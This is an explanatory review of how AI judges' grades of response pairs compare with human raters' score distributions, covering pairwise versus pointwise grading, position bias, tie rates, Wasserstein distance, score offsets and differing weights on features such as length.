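# Calibrating AI judges to the score distributions of human raters on response pairs

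## Human raters, AI judges and response pairs

An AI judge is a language model that grades the responses of other language models. Developers either prompt an ordinary model to grade responses or train a model to do it. They use judges when they don't have enough grades from human raters, the people who read and grade responses and whose grades they would otherwise use. Much of this grading is done on response pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt. One response may be slightly or much better than the other.

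The main reasons for replacing human raters with AI judges are money and time. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, point out that raters have to be recruited and trained, and that the expense recurs with every new model, prompt or use. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) estimates that having three crowd workers spend a minute each on a short text costs about $0.60, while a judge built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs $0.017 and takes two seconds. Experts cost far more. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, collected about 3,000 judgments from practising lawyers on 30 legal tasks and valued the lawyers' time at $48,500. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report that an expert needed more than an hour for each comparison in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work. They trained an automated grader as a cheaper substitute, and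 it agreed with the experts on 66% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on only 71%.

Developers use the grades to compare models, choose among candidate answers, and train models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a panel of judges that compares pairs of finished work on 220 GDPval tasks. The verdicts are converted into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. To choose among answers, a developer draws several for one prompt and has a judge pick the one to keep, as Patwardhan and colleagues did with four candidates and a GPT-5 judge. In training, the judge's verdict becomes the reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a set-up in which a model writes a group of answers and each answer's reward is its average win rate against the others, as decided by the judge. Anthropic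 has Claude rank possible responses, and these rankings can go into the training of later versions.

A judge can be good enough to compare models but not to choose between answers to a single prompt. Random mistakes partly cancel when a comparison of models averages over hundreds of prompts, but there is no averaging when the judge chooses an answer to one prompt.

### Two ways to grade a pair

Suppose a user asks whether cooked rice can go in the freezer. Answer A is "Yes. Cool it quickly, freeze it in flat bags, and reheat it until it steams." Answer B is "Yes, cooked rice freezes well."

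In pointwise scoring, the judge scores each response without seeing the other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which asks the judge to reason first and then give a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. A judge might give answer A an 8 and, in a separate call, answer B a 7. The score gap is the difference between the two scores, here 8 − 7 = +1 in favour of A.

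In pairwise comparison, the judge sees both responses together and says which is better, and sometimes by how much. Its answer is a label from a preference scale, the set of labels the developer allows. For the rice answers, the label might be "A slightly better". The shortest scale has only A and B. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also allows a tie. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) asks for A or B and then for a strength of 1 (slight), 2 (clear) or 3 (decisive). The judge prompt of the Arena-Hard benchmark, reproduced in *EnGRICH* (2026), has a graded scale that starts from "significantly better". *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes a hybrid called pairwise scoring, in which the judge sees both responses at once but gives each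 a number, so the result is again a score gap.

A gap of +1 between two separate scores does not translate by any fixed rule into a side-by-side rating of "slightly better". The two formats can disagree even when the same judge grades the same pair. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had a GPT-5 judge grade 7,000 pairs both ways. When the judge scored each response separately from 0 to 100, the two scores were equal in 59.8% of pairs, because the scores clustered on about 20 values. When it compared the responses side by side and could still declare a tie, it did so in only 3.9% of pairs.

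People may find comparison easier too. Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three planned levels of quality, then asked lawyers to score some against a rubric, a checklist of criteria worth points, and to compare others in pairs. The comparisons took less than half the time and recovered the planned order much better, with a mean rank correlation per task of 0.908, against 0.150 for the rubric scores (1 would be a perfect match). The advantage was smaller for individual judgments, with 67% correct for comparisons and 54% for rubric scores. A checklist of legal criteria is also an unusual kind of pointwise score, so the result may not extend to other kinds. For AI judges, comparison can take longer. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* found that training against a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as training against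 a pointwise one, because every answer in a group has to be compared with the others.

### Score distributions and the distance between them

A score distribution is how often each value of the scale occurs over a set of items. It shows how a judge uses its scale, which a single pair reveals little about. In a hypothetical example, human raters and a judge score the same 100 responses from 1 to 5. The table gives the number of responses at each score and the running total, which is the number of responses with that score or a lower one. The cumulative distribution is the running total as a share of all responses.

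| Score | Humans | Judge | Humans, running total | Judge, running total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| 4 | 25 | 15 | 85 | 95 | 10 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The human and judge scores both average 3.15, so a developer who checked only the mean would miss the difference between their distributions. The judge gave 70 responses a score of 3, while the humans gave that score to 30, and the judge never used the bottom of the scale.

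The Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, puts a number on this. Think of each distribution as a pile of earth spread over five spots in a row. The distance is the least average distance by which the earth must move to turn one pile into the other. On a five-point scale with equal steps there is a short formula, in which F(k) stands for the share of responses that score k or less:

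W = |F_humans(1) − F_judge(1)| + |F_humans(2) − F_judge(2)| + |F_humans(3) − F_judge(3)| + |F_humans(4) − F_judge(4)|

The fifth term is zero because both running totals reach 100% at the top of the scale, as *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes for a ten-point version. With the numbers in the table, W = 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.60, so a score has to move six tenths of a point on average.

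The formula counts the single-point moves needed to turn the judge's score distribution into the humans'. The humans put ten responses at 1 and the judge put none there, so ten of the judge's responses must move down from 2 to 1. Twenty must move down from 3 to 2. The judge has 80 responses at 3 or below and the humans have 60, so twenty must move up from 3 to 4, and ten must move up from 4 to 5. That makes 60 moves across 100 responses, an average of 0.6 points per response. To compare scales of different lengths, *ChronoCulture* (2026) divides this average by the widest possible move, here 4 points, which gives 0.15.

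Subasic and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein distance to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common alternative from information theory, because the divergence treats scores as unordered categories. It therefore counts giving 4s where people gave 5s the same as giving 1s, whereas the Wasserstein distance is larger for the 1s. However, the Wasserstein distance compares only the overall distributions and ignores which response received which score. A judge could give the right number of each score, but to the wrong responses, and still have a distance of zero. The same calculation works for score gaps, which range from −4 to +4, and has the same limitation.

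### The order of presentation

In pairwise comparison, judges often favour a response because of its position. Scoring each response separately avoids this position bias. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) isolated the effect with four small open models. On a set of 100 pairs, repeating the question in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the two responses changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge.

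The repeat run makes this convincing because it shows that the judges Shaik and colleagues tested did not waver. A judge that wavers, picking its favourite with probability p each time, will also reverse its verdict on a share 2p(1 − p) of pairs. That share never exceeds one half, so a reversal rate below 50% cannot on its own separate wavering from position bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) has this problem with two of its judges. The judges in Shaik and colleagues' study were also less accurate on the pairs where their verdicts flipped. On the study's larger set of pairs, the verdict from the first order matched the benchmark's reference answer 60–69% of the time when it survived the swap and 47–51% when it did not, which is about what chance would give.

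Stronger models also reverse decisions when the responses swap places, at least on close pairs. Ai and colleagues asked eight frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to compare responses that differed only in where an advertisement appeared, and even the most consistent models reversed roughly a quarter of their decisions. Zarei and colleagues compared news summaries of nearly equal length and found reversals on 24% to 53% of pairs when the judge had to name a winner. The favoured position could depend on where the article appeared in the prompt. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1's reversals favoured the first summary by 52 to 1, and when it came after them, they favoured the second by 3.6 to 1. In most cases, the advantage went to the summary next to the article. Zarei and colleagues think judges fall back on position when they find little else to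 distinguish the summaries. This fits another of their results, that disagreement between the two orders fell by 44–65% when the judge could answer "Equal" and had to reflect on each criterion before choosing.

The usual remedy for position bias is to show every pair in both orders and combine the verdicts. Wang and colleagues average the two outputs. *Who Judges Matters* scores a pair as zero, effectively a tie, when the verdicts contradict each other. This removes the advantage of the favoured position, but it also removes any real preference the judge had on that pair. It also changes the distribution of labels, since a judge that reverses its verdict on a quarter of pairs ends up with ties on at least a quarter of them, even if it never called one. Ai and colleagues randomised the order for human raters, which spreads any position bias evenly over the data but leaves it in each individual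 label.

### Agreement on the winner and agreement on the scores

In the rice example, the judge gave the two answers 8 and 7. If human raters would have given them 9 and 4, the judge picked the right winner but put the difference at 1 point instead of 5. If they would have given 7 and 8, the judge was within a point on both answers but picked the wrong winner. Picking the wrong winner matters to a developer who is choosing the better answer, while misjudging the difference matters to one who wants to know how much a new model improves on the old one.

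An AI judge can agree with a human rater about which response in a pair is better but disagree about how much better it is. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), an AI judge and a human rater scored 20 pairs of code samples, each with a raw version and one tidied up by a model. Both preferred the tidied version in nearly every pair, but the gap between the judge's scores for the two versions was 2.8 times as large as the human's. One rater and 20 pairs are too few to show whose gap was more accurate, but a check that compared only their preferences would have missed the difference.

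Exact agreement with human scores can be just as misleading. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares two judges with experts on the fluency of 1,600 summaries. The experts' median score was 5 out of 5 for 86% of the summaries, and the judges matched the experts on only 13% and 25%, mostly because they gave lower scores. Still, their unrounded scores had modest rank correlations with the experts' scores, of 0.25 and 0.30. A judge that gave every summary a 5 would have matched the experts 86% of the time but could not have ranked any summary above another.

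Studies often report correlation, which tests whether a judge and human raters put responses in the same order. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median correlation of 0.69 between judges and experts across 13 studies, and advises interpreting it separately from agreement on the labels themselves. Correlation can also overstate how well a judge ranks answers to the same prompt. Landesberg took 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each and found a correlation of 0.47 between the judge's scores and the reference scores. Much of that came from differences between prompts. Some drew good answers from every model and others drew poor ones, and the judge's scores reflected this. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation dropped to 0.27, and letting the judge choose the best answer achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have.

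To learn how a judge's scores relate to human ones, a developer needs both for the same items. A small set of items that both the judge and human raters have graded is called an anchor set. Subasic and colleagues use an anchor set to fit a correction to the judge's scores, then apply the correction to responses that no human has read. Fitting such a correction is one of several things that people mean by calibrating a judge. For response pairs, the correction has to estimate what human raters would have said when, for example, the judge gives one answer an 8 and the other a 7.

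## How human raters' judgments of response pairs are distributed

The distribution of human labels depends partly on which labels the raters can choose from. NVIDIA has published two datasets in which raters give a strength of preference, and neither has a tie option. For the older one, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five raters compared each pair. They could call one response slightly better, better or much better than the other, or declare neither valid. The researchers left out ties because they wanted raters to look closely at small differences instead of avoiding a choice.

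Raters label each pair from −3 (response 1 much better) to +3 (response 2 much better), with no zero. To get one label per pair, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues took the three labels closest together, dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points, and rounded their average to a whole number. Response 2 was rated better in 41.6% of pairs and response 1 in 36.5%. "Slightly better" accounts for 33% of all pairs and the two stronger labels together for about 45%. The average rounded to zero in the remaining 22%.

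No rater called these zero-scoring pairs ties. Under the rules above, three labels can round to zero only if all three are "slightly better" and one rater disagrees with the other two about which response is better. A developer who fits a judge's ties to these zeros is therefore fitting them to 2–1 votes over a small difference.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same scale on 40,476 pairs, and the shape of the distribution varied with the type of prompt. For general, science and coding prompts it had two peaks, near "better" on each side. For multilingual prompts it had one peak near zero, like the older dataset. Scale AI supplied the raters for the first three types, and another vendor, Translated, supplied the multilingual ones. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trained its raters to give stronger judgments, but they also suggest that the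 multilingual prompts were easier, which left less room for the responses to differ. The prompts seem the better explanation, because Scale AI's raters also labelled the older dataset and their labels had a single peak. Under the guidelines, a rater who considers two responses tied should slightly prefer the shorter one, so some of the "slightly better" labels record only length.

Raters often choose a tie when they can. In MultiPref, two experts and two crowdworkers rated each of 10,461 pairs as a clear preference, a slight preference or a tie. After filtering the pairs by length, *ResponseRank* (2025) counts 26% of these ratings as ties. On Chatbot Arena, a public website described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for either answer, "tie" or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting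 Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and found that 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", so fewer than two-thirds of the votes named a winner.

A pooled tie rate can hide large differences between raters. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, one rater never called a tie and another did so on 25.7% of pairs. When the raters scored items one at a time from 1 to 5, one used the extreme scores 10% of the time and another 81%.

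When people compare two responses, they also see differences that their separate scores don't show. The HelpSteer2 raters scored each response for helpfulness before comparing the two, and in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores they still had a consistent preference. Overall, the score gap and the preference correlated at 0.90. Some of that correlation comes from the rating guidelines if the older ones resembled the newer ones, which tie the strength of a preference to the difference in helpfulness.

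### How close most comparisons are

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) measures how closely matched two models are by the preference margin, which is one model's share of the votes, excluding ties, minus one half. If 60% of those votes go to model B, the margin is 0.10. Lee calculated the margin for 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 decisive votes, and for 15 pairs on MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of questions.

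Each margin pools votes on many prompts, so it describes a pair of models rather than any one pair of responses. Two models can have a margin near zero because their answers are always about equally good, or because each wins clearly on half the prompts.

The number of decisive votes needed to detect a margin δ is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² / 4δ² ≈ 2.63 / δ²

This gives a 90% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one when none exists. Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed.

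| | Arena margin | Votes needed | MT-Bench margin | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.321 | 26 | 0.285 | 32 |
| 25th percentile | 0.190 | 73 | 0.187 | 75 |
| 10th percentile | 0.082 | 395 | 0.047 | 1,175 |

Only a minority of comparisons in these figures have small margins, although Lee's abstract describes most comparisons that way. A margin of 0.321 means that the stronger model won 82% of the decisive votes. Six of the 34 Arena pairs (17.6%) had margins of 0.10 or less, with a median of 0.072, which takes 506 votes to detect. On MT-Bench, three of the 15 pairs had margins that small, with a median of 0.037, which takes 1,878 votes to detect. Lee attributes the large typical margin to selection, because pairs with a clear winner attract more votes. However, Chiang and colleagues say that Arena's sampling concentrates votes on models of similar strength, which would have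 the opposite effect.

The close cases matter more than their number suggests, because a developer testing a small improvement is comparing two similar models. Lee also found margins of 0.10 or less in 14% of comparisons between generated images and 41% of comparisons between coding models. Those figures are less reliable because they include comparisons with as few as ten decisive votes, where the margin has a standard error of about 0.16.

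Lee advises developers to run a pilot of 30 to 100 votes and put the resulting margin into the formula. In Lee's example, one model wins 56% of 50 votes, so the margin is 0.06 and the formula gives 731 votes. But the standard error with 50 votes is 0.07, so the true margin could plausibly be zero or 0.20, and a pilot of that size can rule out little besides a very large difference.

### What ties mean and how to count them

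Ties are more common when two models are close. The median tie rate was 11.4% across Lee's Arena pairs and 21.1% across those with margins of 0.10 or less. The correlation between tie rate and margin was −0.575. This suggests that raters call a tie when two answers are about equally good.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, think that ties depend more on the prompt than on the gap between the models' ratings. In 106,000 Arena votes, models with similar ratings drew about as often as models with quite different ones, and only the tenth of matchups with the largest gaps drew slightly less often. In a sample of 3,000 votes, draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts that GPT-4.1 rated very easy and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. For example, a weak model and a strong one can both explain correctly whether cooked rice can go in the freezer.

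The two findings may be compatible. Tang and colleagues report draws in 30–40% of votes, which suggests that their draws include votes for "both are bad". Those votes depend on how good the answers are, as well as how close they are in quality. Lee also averages over hundreds of prompts for each pair of models, so differences between prompts partly cancel out.

Lee tried three ways of counting ties. Suppose 48 of 100 raters prefer model A, 32 prefer model B and 20 call a tie.

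| Treatment of ties | A's share in the example | Margin in the example | Lee's 10th-percentile margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 48 of 80 (60%) | 0.10 | 0.133 |
| Half a vote to each model | 58 of 100 (58%) | 0.08 | 0.105 |
| Count them against the first-listed model, here A | 48 of 100 (48%) | −0.02 | 0.093 |

If a share t of the votes are ties, splitting each tie equally between the models multiplies the margin by (1 − t), here 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08. The last method gives every tie to the model listed second. Lee calls it pessimistic, and in the example it erases A's lead. But if B were listed first, A would receive the ties and its margin would rise to 0.18, so the method is pessimistic only when the stronger model is listed first.

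Lee concludes that including ties makes differences harder to detect. The reported number of votes needed at the 10th percentile rises from 186 to 300 when ties count as half-votes, and to 385 under the pessimistic count. These numbers don't match Lee's formula, and the starting margin of 0.133 differs from the 0.082 in the main results, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the vote counts themselves.

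The formula overstates how many votes are needed when ties count as half-votes, because it assumes that every vote is 0 or 1, and half-votes vary less than that. In the example, a developer who drops ties needs 263 decisive votes, or about 329 votes in all. A developer who counts half-votes and adjusts the formula for their smaller variation also needs about 329. Dropping ties therefore requires no extra votes to find out which model is ahead, but it discards the tie rate, which a developer needs to check whether a judge calls ties as often as people do.

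### What a 60/40 split can mean

When 60% of raters prefer answer A, the preference probability is 0.6. That could be noise, with every rater unsure and picking A six times out of ten. It could also be a settled difference of taste, with 60% always choosing A because they like detail and 40% always choosing B because they like brevity. The preference probability is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

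Asking the same raters to judge a pair again would help show whether their split comes from noise or taste. Raters will reverse their earlier choices about half the time if the split is noise, and never if it is taste. This test requires knowing who gave which label, but *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that few datasets with several raters per pair keep each rater's labels.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined why raters disagree. They selected pairs on which raters preferred opposite responses, excluding those where no rater had more than a slight preference. These made up 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Raters had strong preferences in opposite directions on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. For HelpSteer2, the researchers inferred preferences from the difference between the two responses' separate scores.

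Zhang and colleagues then read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes of disagreement to each. They listed length and level of detail as a cause in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and errors in the responses in only 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste or unclear prompts. That is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the responses, and two responses can differ in length without that being why the raters disagreed. The researchers also agreed only moderately with one another about the causes (Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement).

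With few raters per pair, it's hard to tell how divided people are. If the true split is 60/40 and the raters choose independently, four raters will be unanimous 16% of the time, and most of them will pick the less popular response 18% of the time. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the share of votes in MultiPref as a training target, but with four raters that share can only be a multiple of 25%.

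### Different raters, different distributions

The choice of raters can matter more than the choice of judge. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used SummEval, in which three experts and five crowdworkers scored the same 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The scores of one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' average, depending on the criterion.

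The crowdworkers agreed with each other, so carelessness doesn't explain why the judge's scores correlated less with theirs than with the experts'. Each crowdworker's scores had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four. Narayanan estimates the reliability of the panels' averages at 0.83 for the crowdworkers and 0.79 for the experts, where 1 means no rater noise. A weak judge doesn't explain the gap either. The experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge did. Moving from the smallest version of the judge to one 64 times as large raised its average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowdworkers stayed near zero.

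The two panels seem to have responded to different things. The summaries came from sixteen systems, and differences between systems explained 18–34% of the variation in the experts' scores but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', no more than expected by chance. The source article explained 11–16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

The experts also rated in two rounds and could see one another's first scores during the second, while the crowdworkers rated once. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was 0.49 for the crowdworkers. For the experts, it rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second, so they agreed less than the crowdworkers did before seeing one another's scores. Narayanan doesn't claim that either panel is right. A human score distribution depends on the panel and the rating procedure, so a developer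 who reports that a judge matches human raters should name both.

This evidence concerns scores for single summaries. Pairs could be different, since taking the difference between the scores of two summaries of the same article cancels out anything that raters added or took off because of the article.

Panels differ less in studies that compare them on response pairs. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-rate a sample of Arena pairs. The students agreed with the original voters on 73–83% of them and with each other on 79–90%. But GPT-4-Turbo's win rate against GPT-3.5-Turbo was 76% according to the voters and 83% and 89% according to the two students. *Whose Gold?* compared panels on MultiPref and MT-Bench and found large disagreement on individual pairs, but switching panels did not change the order of the six models in either dataset. A developer might therefore get the same ranking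 from two panels but different win rates.

The distribution can also change over time. Chen and colleagues followed Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed and found that the share of "both are bad" rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The share of ties stayed flat, and the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat in 2024. The rise appeared among votes from the same people, so new voters can't explain all of it. Chen and colleagues think better models raised people's expectations. They controlled for the language, type and difficulty of the prompts, but did not have the prompts themselves and could have missed subtler changes in what people asked. An anchor set from early 2024 would still have predicted well which model's answers voters preferred that August, but would have understated how often they rejected both.

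## How AI judges' scores differ from human scores

Even when the panel of human raters stays the same, a judge's scores can differ from theirs in four ways. The judge can score everything higher or lower, spread its scores over a narrower or wider range, give tied scores to a different share of pairs, or give different weight to some feature of the responses, such as length. The table shows these differences using invented scores from 1 to 10 for the two rice answers.

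| Grader | Answer A | Answer B | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 8 | 4 | +4 |
| Judge that adds 1 point to every score | 9 | 5 | +4 |
| Judge that halves each score's distance from 6 | 7 | 5 | +2 |
| Judge that widens each score's distance from 6 by half | 9 | 3 | +6 |
| Judge that scores both answers the same | 6 | 6 | 0 (tie) |
| Judge that adds 3 points for brevity | 8 | 7 | +1 |

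Apart from ties, these differences fit into one formula:

J(x) = a + b × H(x) + w × f(x)

H(x) is the human score of response x, J(x) is the judge's score, and f(x) is the amount of some feature, such as brevity. Real scores also contain random error. If b is 1 and w is 0, the judge is off by the same amount, a, on every response. A b below 1 compresses the human range and a b above 1 stretches it. If w isn't 0, the judge rewards or penalises the feature more than people do. The score gap is then:

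J(A) − J(B) = b × [H(A) − H(B)] + w × [f(A) − f(B)]

The offset a cancels out of the score gap, so a judge that is lenient by the same amount on every response gives the same gaps as human raters. Differences in range or weights change the gaps.

### Constant offsets

The usual measure of an offset is the judge's average score minus the human average on the same items. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, measured it for relevance assessment, where a rater decides how well a passage answers a search query. They had four small open models grade passages that human raters had graded from 0 (non-relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant) in two public collections of search results. The judges' grades were 0.46 to 0.90 points higher on average. Depending on the judge and the collection, the judge graded 45–67% of passages higher than the human raters did and only 5–12%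 lower.

This offset varies between passages. The judges often gave non-relevant passages a 1 or a 2 but rarely a 3, and no judge can overrate a passage that people gave a 3, the highest grade. Compression, where a judge pulls every grade towards the middle of the scale, would also make it overrate passages on average if most of them were poor. To tell leniency from compression, a developer can plot the judge's average score at each human score. A constant offset gives a line parallel to the diagonal, and compression gives a flatter one.

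Judges can be severe as well as lenient. The two fluency judges described earlier mostly gave lower scores than the experts did.

A constant offset cancels when the same judge scores both responses in a pair, but not when the scores come from different graders. Suppose people graded last year's model from 0 to 3 and an AI judge grades this year's. If the judge scores 0.9 points higher than people do, this year's model would look much better even if the two were equally good.

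### Compressed and stretched ranges

The clearest example of stretching comes from *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, where the gap between the judge's scores for raw and tidied code was 2.8 times as large as the human rater's. The judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) and the rater scored the same 20 pairs from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The table gives their average scores.

| Criterion | Human, raw | Human, tidied | Human gap | Judge, raw | Judge, tidied | Judge gap |
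|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming clarity | 2.05 | 4.60 | 2.55 | 1.10 | 4.65 | 3.55 |
| Structural clarity | 3.65 | 4.25 | 0.60 | 3.15 | 4.50 | 1.35 |
| Comment usefulness | 1.45 | 4.90 | 3.45 | 1.00 | 4.85 | 3.85 |
| Overall usefulness | 3.00 | 4.25 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 4.75 | 3.45 |

The judge and the rater disagreed mostly about the raw code. For overall usefulness, the judge scored the raw code 1.70 points lower than the rater did and the tidied code 0.50 points higher. The judge's gap between the two versions was 1.1 times the rater's for comments but 2.3 times for structure, so no single value of b would correct the scores on all four criteria.

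The two graders' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.77 across all 40 samples, half of them raw code and half tidied. This suggests that they ranked the samples similarly, but a judge would have a high correlation even if it could only tell raw code from tidied code.

The human scores also have limits. They come from one volunteer, who didn't know the study's hypotheses and had no experience of reverse engineering. When the volunteer rated four of the pairs a second time, only 25% of the scores stayed the same, and the average change was 0.94 points. Noise of that size makes individual scores unreliable, but it is unlikely to explain why the judge's average gap over 20 pairs was 2.2 points larger than the volunteer's, especially since the judge's gap was larger in 17 of them. It's less clear which grader was right, because an experienced engineer might rate raw code as low as the judge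 did.

Other judges use a narrower range of scores than humans do. *MAGIC* (Jordan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, to score 48 practice essays for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. Separate copies of the model scored five traits, such as organisation and grammar, from 0 to 6. Their scores stayed near the middle of the scale, while the human scores covered all of it. The paper shows this in a chart but doesn't quantify the difference. The difference may be smaller on ordinary essays, because the test's publisher released these as worked examples of its scoring, and they probably cover the scale more evenly.

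A judge can exaggerate the difference between two groups of responses while scoring the responses within each group more alike than a human rater does. For example, a human rater might give three raw code samples 2, 3 and 4 and their tidied versions 4, 4 and 5, while a judge gives the raw samples 1, 1 and 2 and the tidied ones 5, 5 and 5. The gap between the group averages grows from 1.33 to 3.67, but the judge's scores vary less than the rater's within both groups. The comment scores in the table show a similar pattern. The judge's average for raw code was 1.00 on a scale that starts at 1, so it must have given all 20 raw samples a 1, while the human rater's scores for them varied.

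The same judge might therefore exaggerate the gap between a weak model and a strong one but shrink the gap between two similar models. A developer who measures b on one kind of pair can't assume it will be the same on the other.

### Ties

If human raters tie 20 of 100 pairs and a judge ties 5, the judge picks a winner in at least 15 pairs that the raters consider equal.

A judge declares a tie by choosing that option on the preference scale. Researchers can also infer a tie when a judge that has to name a winner picks a different response after they swap the order. Yu and colleagues counted ties this way, using human grades to sort passages into best, acceptable and unacceptable. They paired passages from different groups and showed each pair to the judge in both orders. The verdict reversed on 24% to 45% of pairs, depending on the judge and the collection. The 24% is probably a misprint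 for 30%, because that judge's correct, wrong and reversed verdicts add up to only 94%. When a judge picked the same passage in both orders, that passage had the higher human grade 85–93% of the time.

The human tie rate on these pairs is zero only because Yu and colleagues left out pairs from the same group. The raters also graded each passage separately, and they might have called some pairs ties if they had compared the passages side by side.

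On about 75% of the pairs where swapping the passages reversed the verdict, the judge gave its answer a probability above 0.95 in both orders. Yu and colleagues interpret a reversal as the judge rating the two passages equally relevant, but in that case the probability should have been close to 0.5. The high probabilities look more like position bias. Both explanations could hold if judges fall back on position when the content differs little, as Zarei and colleagues suggest. Reversals were more common when the human grades were closer, as this would predict, but they also occurred on nearly a third of the pairs that matched a best passage with an unacceptable one.

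Inferred and declared tie rates are therefore not comparable. Chatbot Arena voters declared ties in 18.7% of votes, but an inferred rate of 40% for a judge doesn't show that it rates more pairs as equal than those voters did. For a fair comparison, people and judges need the same tie option on the same pairs, and the developer has to report reversals separately.

### Different weight on features

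An AI judge and a human rater can both notice that one answer is longer and the other is better sourced, but disagree about whether length or sourcing matters more. Of the four differences, this one is most likely to change which answer wins.

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with people on data analysis. Users of the DSArena website upload data with a question, two unnamed models each produce a full report, and the user votes for one. On 500 of these comparisons, GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the user's vote 66.2% of the time, MiMo V2.6 Pro 66.6% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 67.2%. Each comparison has only one human vote, so the data don't show how often two users would have agreed. In GDPval, two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, so 67% might be close to the highest agreement a judge could reach.

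To find out why users and judges disagreed, Sun and colleagues took all the pairs in which one report had more of some feature, such as figures, and counted how often each group chose that report.

| Report chosen | Users | Average of the three judges | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% | +13.0 |
| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% | +11.3 |
| Shorter running time | 37.4% | 31.1% | +6.3 |
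| More generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% | −6.8 |
| More tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% | −7.3 |

The judges favoured reports with more tool calls (steps in which the model runs code or uses another program) and more generated files, and they stressed validation and statistical support in their written explanations. Users favoured reports with more figures and pages.

The results for figures and pages show the largest differences but are doubtful. Across all 2,038 votes on the site, the report with more figures won 57.2% of the time and the one with more pages 50.4%. These rates are 12 and 18 points lower than in the sample of 500, far more than chance would produce. Either the sample is unusual or the two counts differ in some other way. For tool calls and files, the users' rates in the sample are within four points of those in the full data, so these smaller differences seem more reliable.

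Sun and colleagues also looked at 37 comparisons in which all three judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The judges chose the more correct report in 68–78% of these, and users chose it in 41%. The judges decided which report was more correct, and users may have disagreed, so this doesn't prove that users prefer better figures to correct results.

A difference in weights doesn't cancel out over many prompts as random mistakes do, because a judge that favours tool calls will favour the same models on every prompt. Sun and colleagues ranked the 12 models on the site by the users' votes and again by each judge's votes on the 500 comparisons. The rank correlations between the users' ranking and the judges' were only 0.46 to 0.64. Some of the disagreement is noise, since each model appeared in only about 83 comparisons.

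Another way to study a judge's weights is to change one feature of a response and leave the rest alone. Yu and colleagues had a model shorten or lengthen passages without changing their meaning. Shortening lowered the relevance grades from all four judges. Lengthening raised low grades but sometimes lowered high ones. Switching between active and passive voice made almost no difference. This shows that length affects the judges, but people might also have graded the shorter passages lower. Showing that judges and people weigh length differently would require both to grade the same edited passages.

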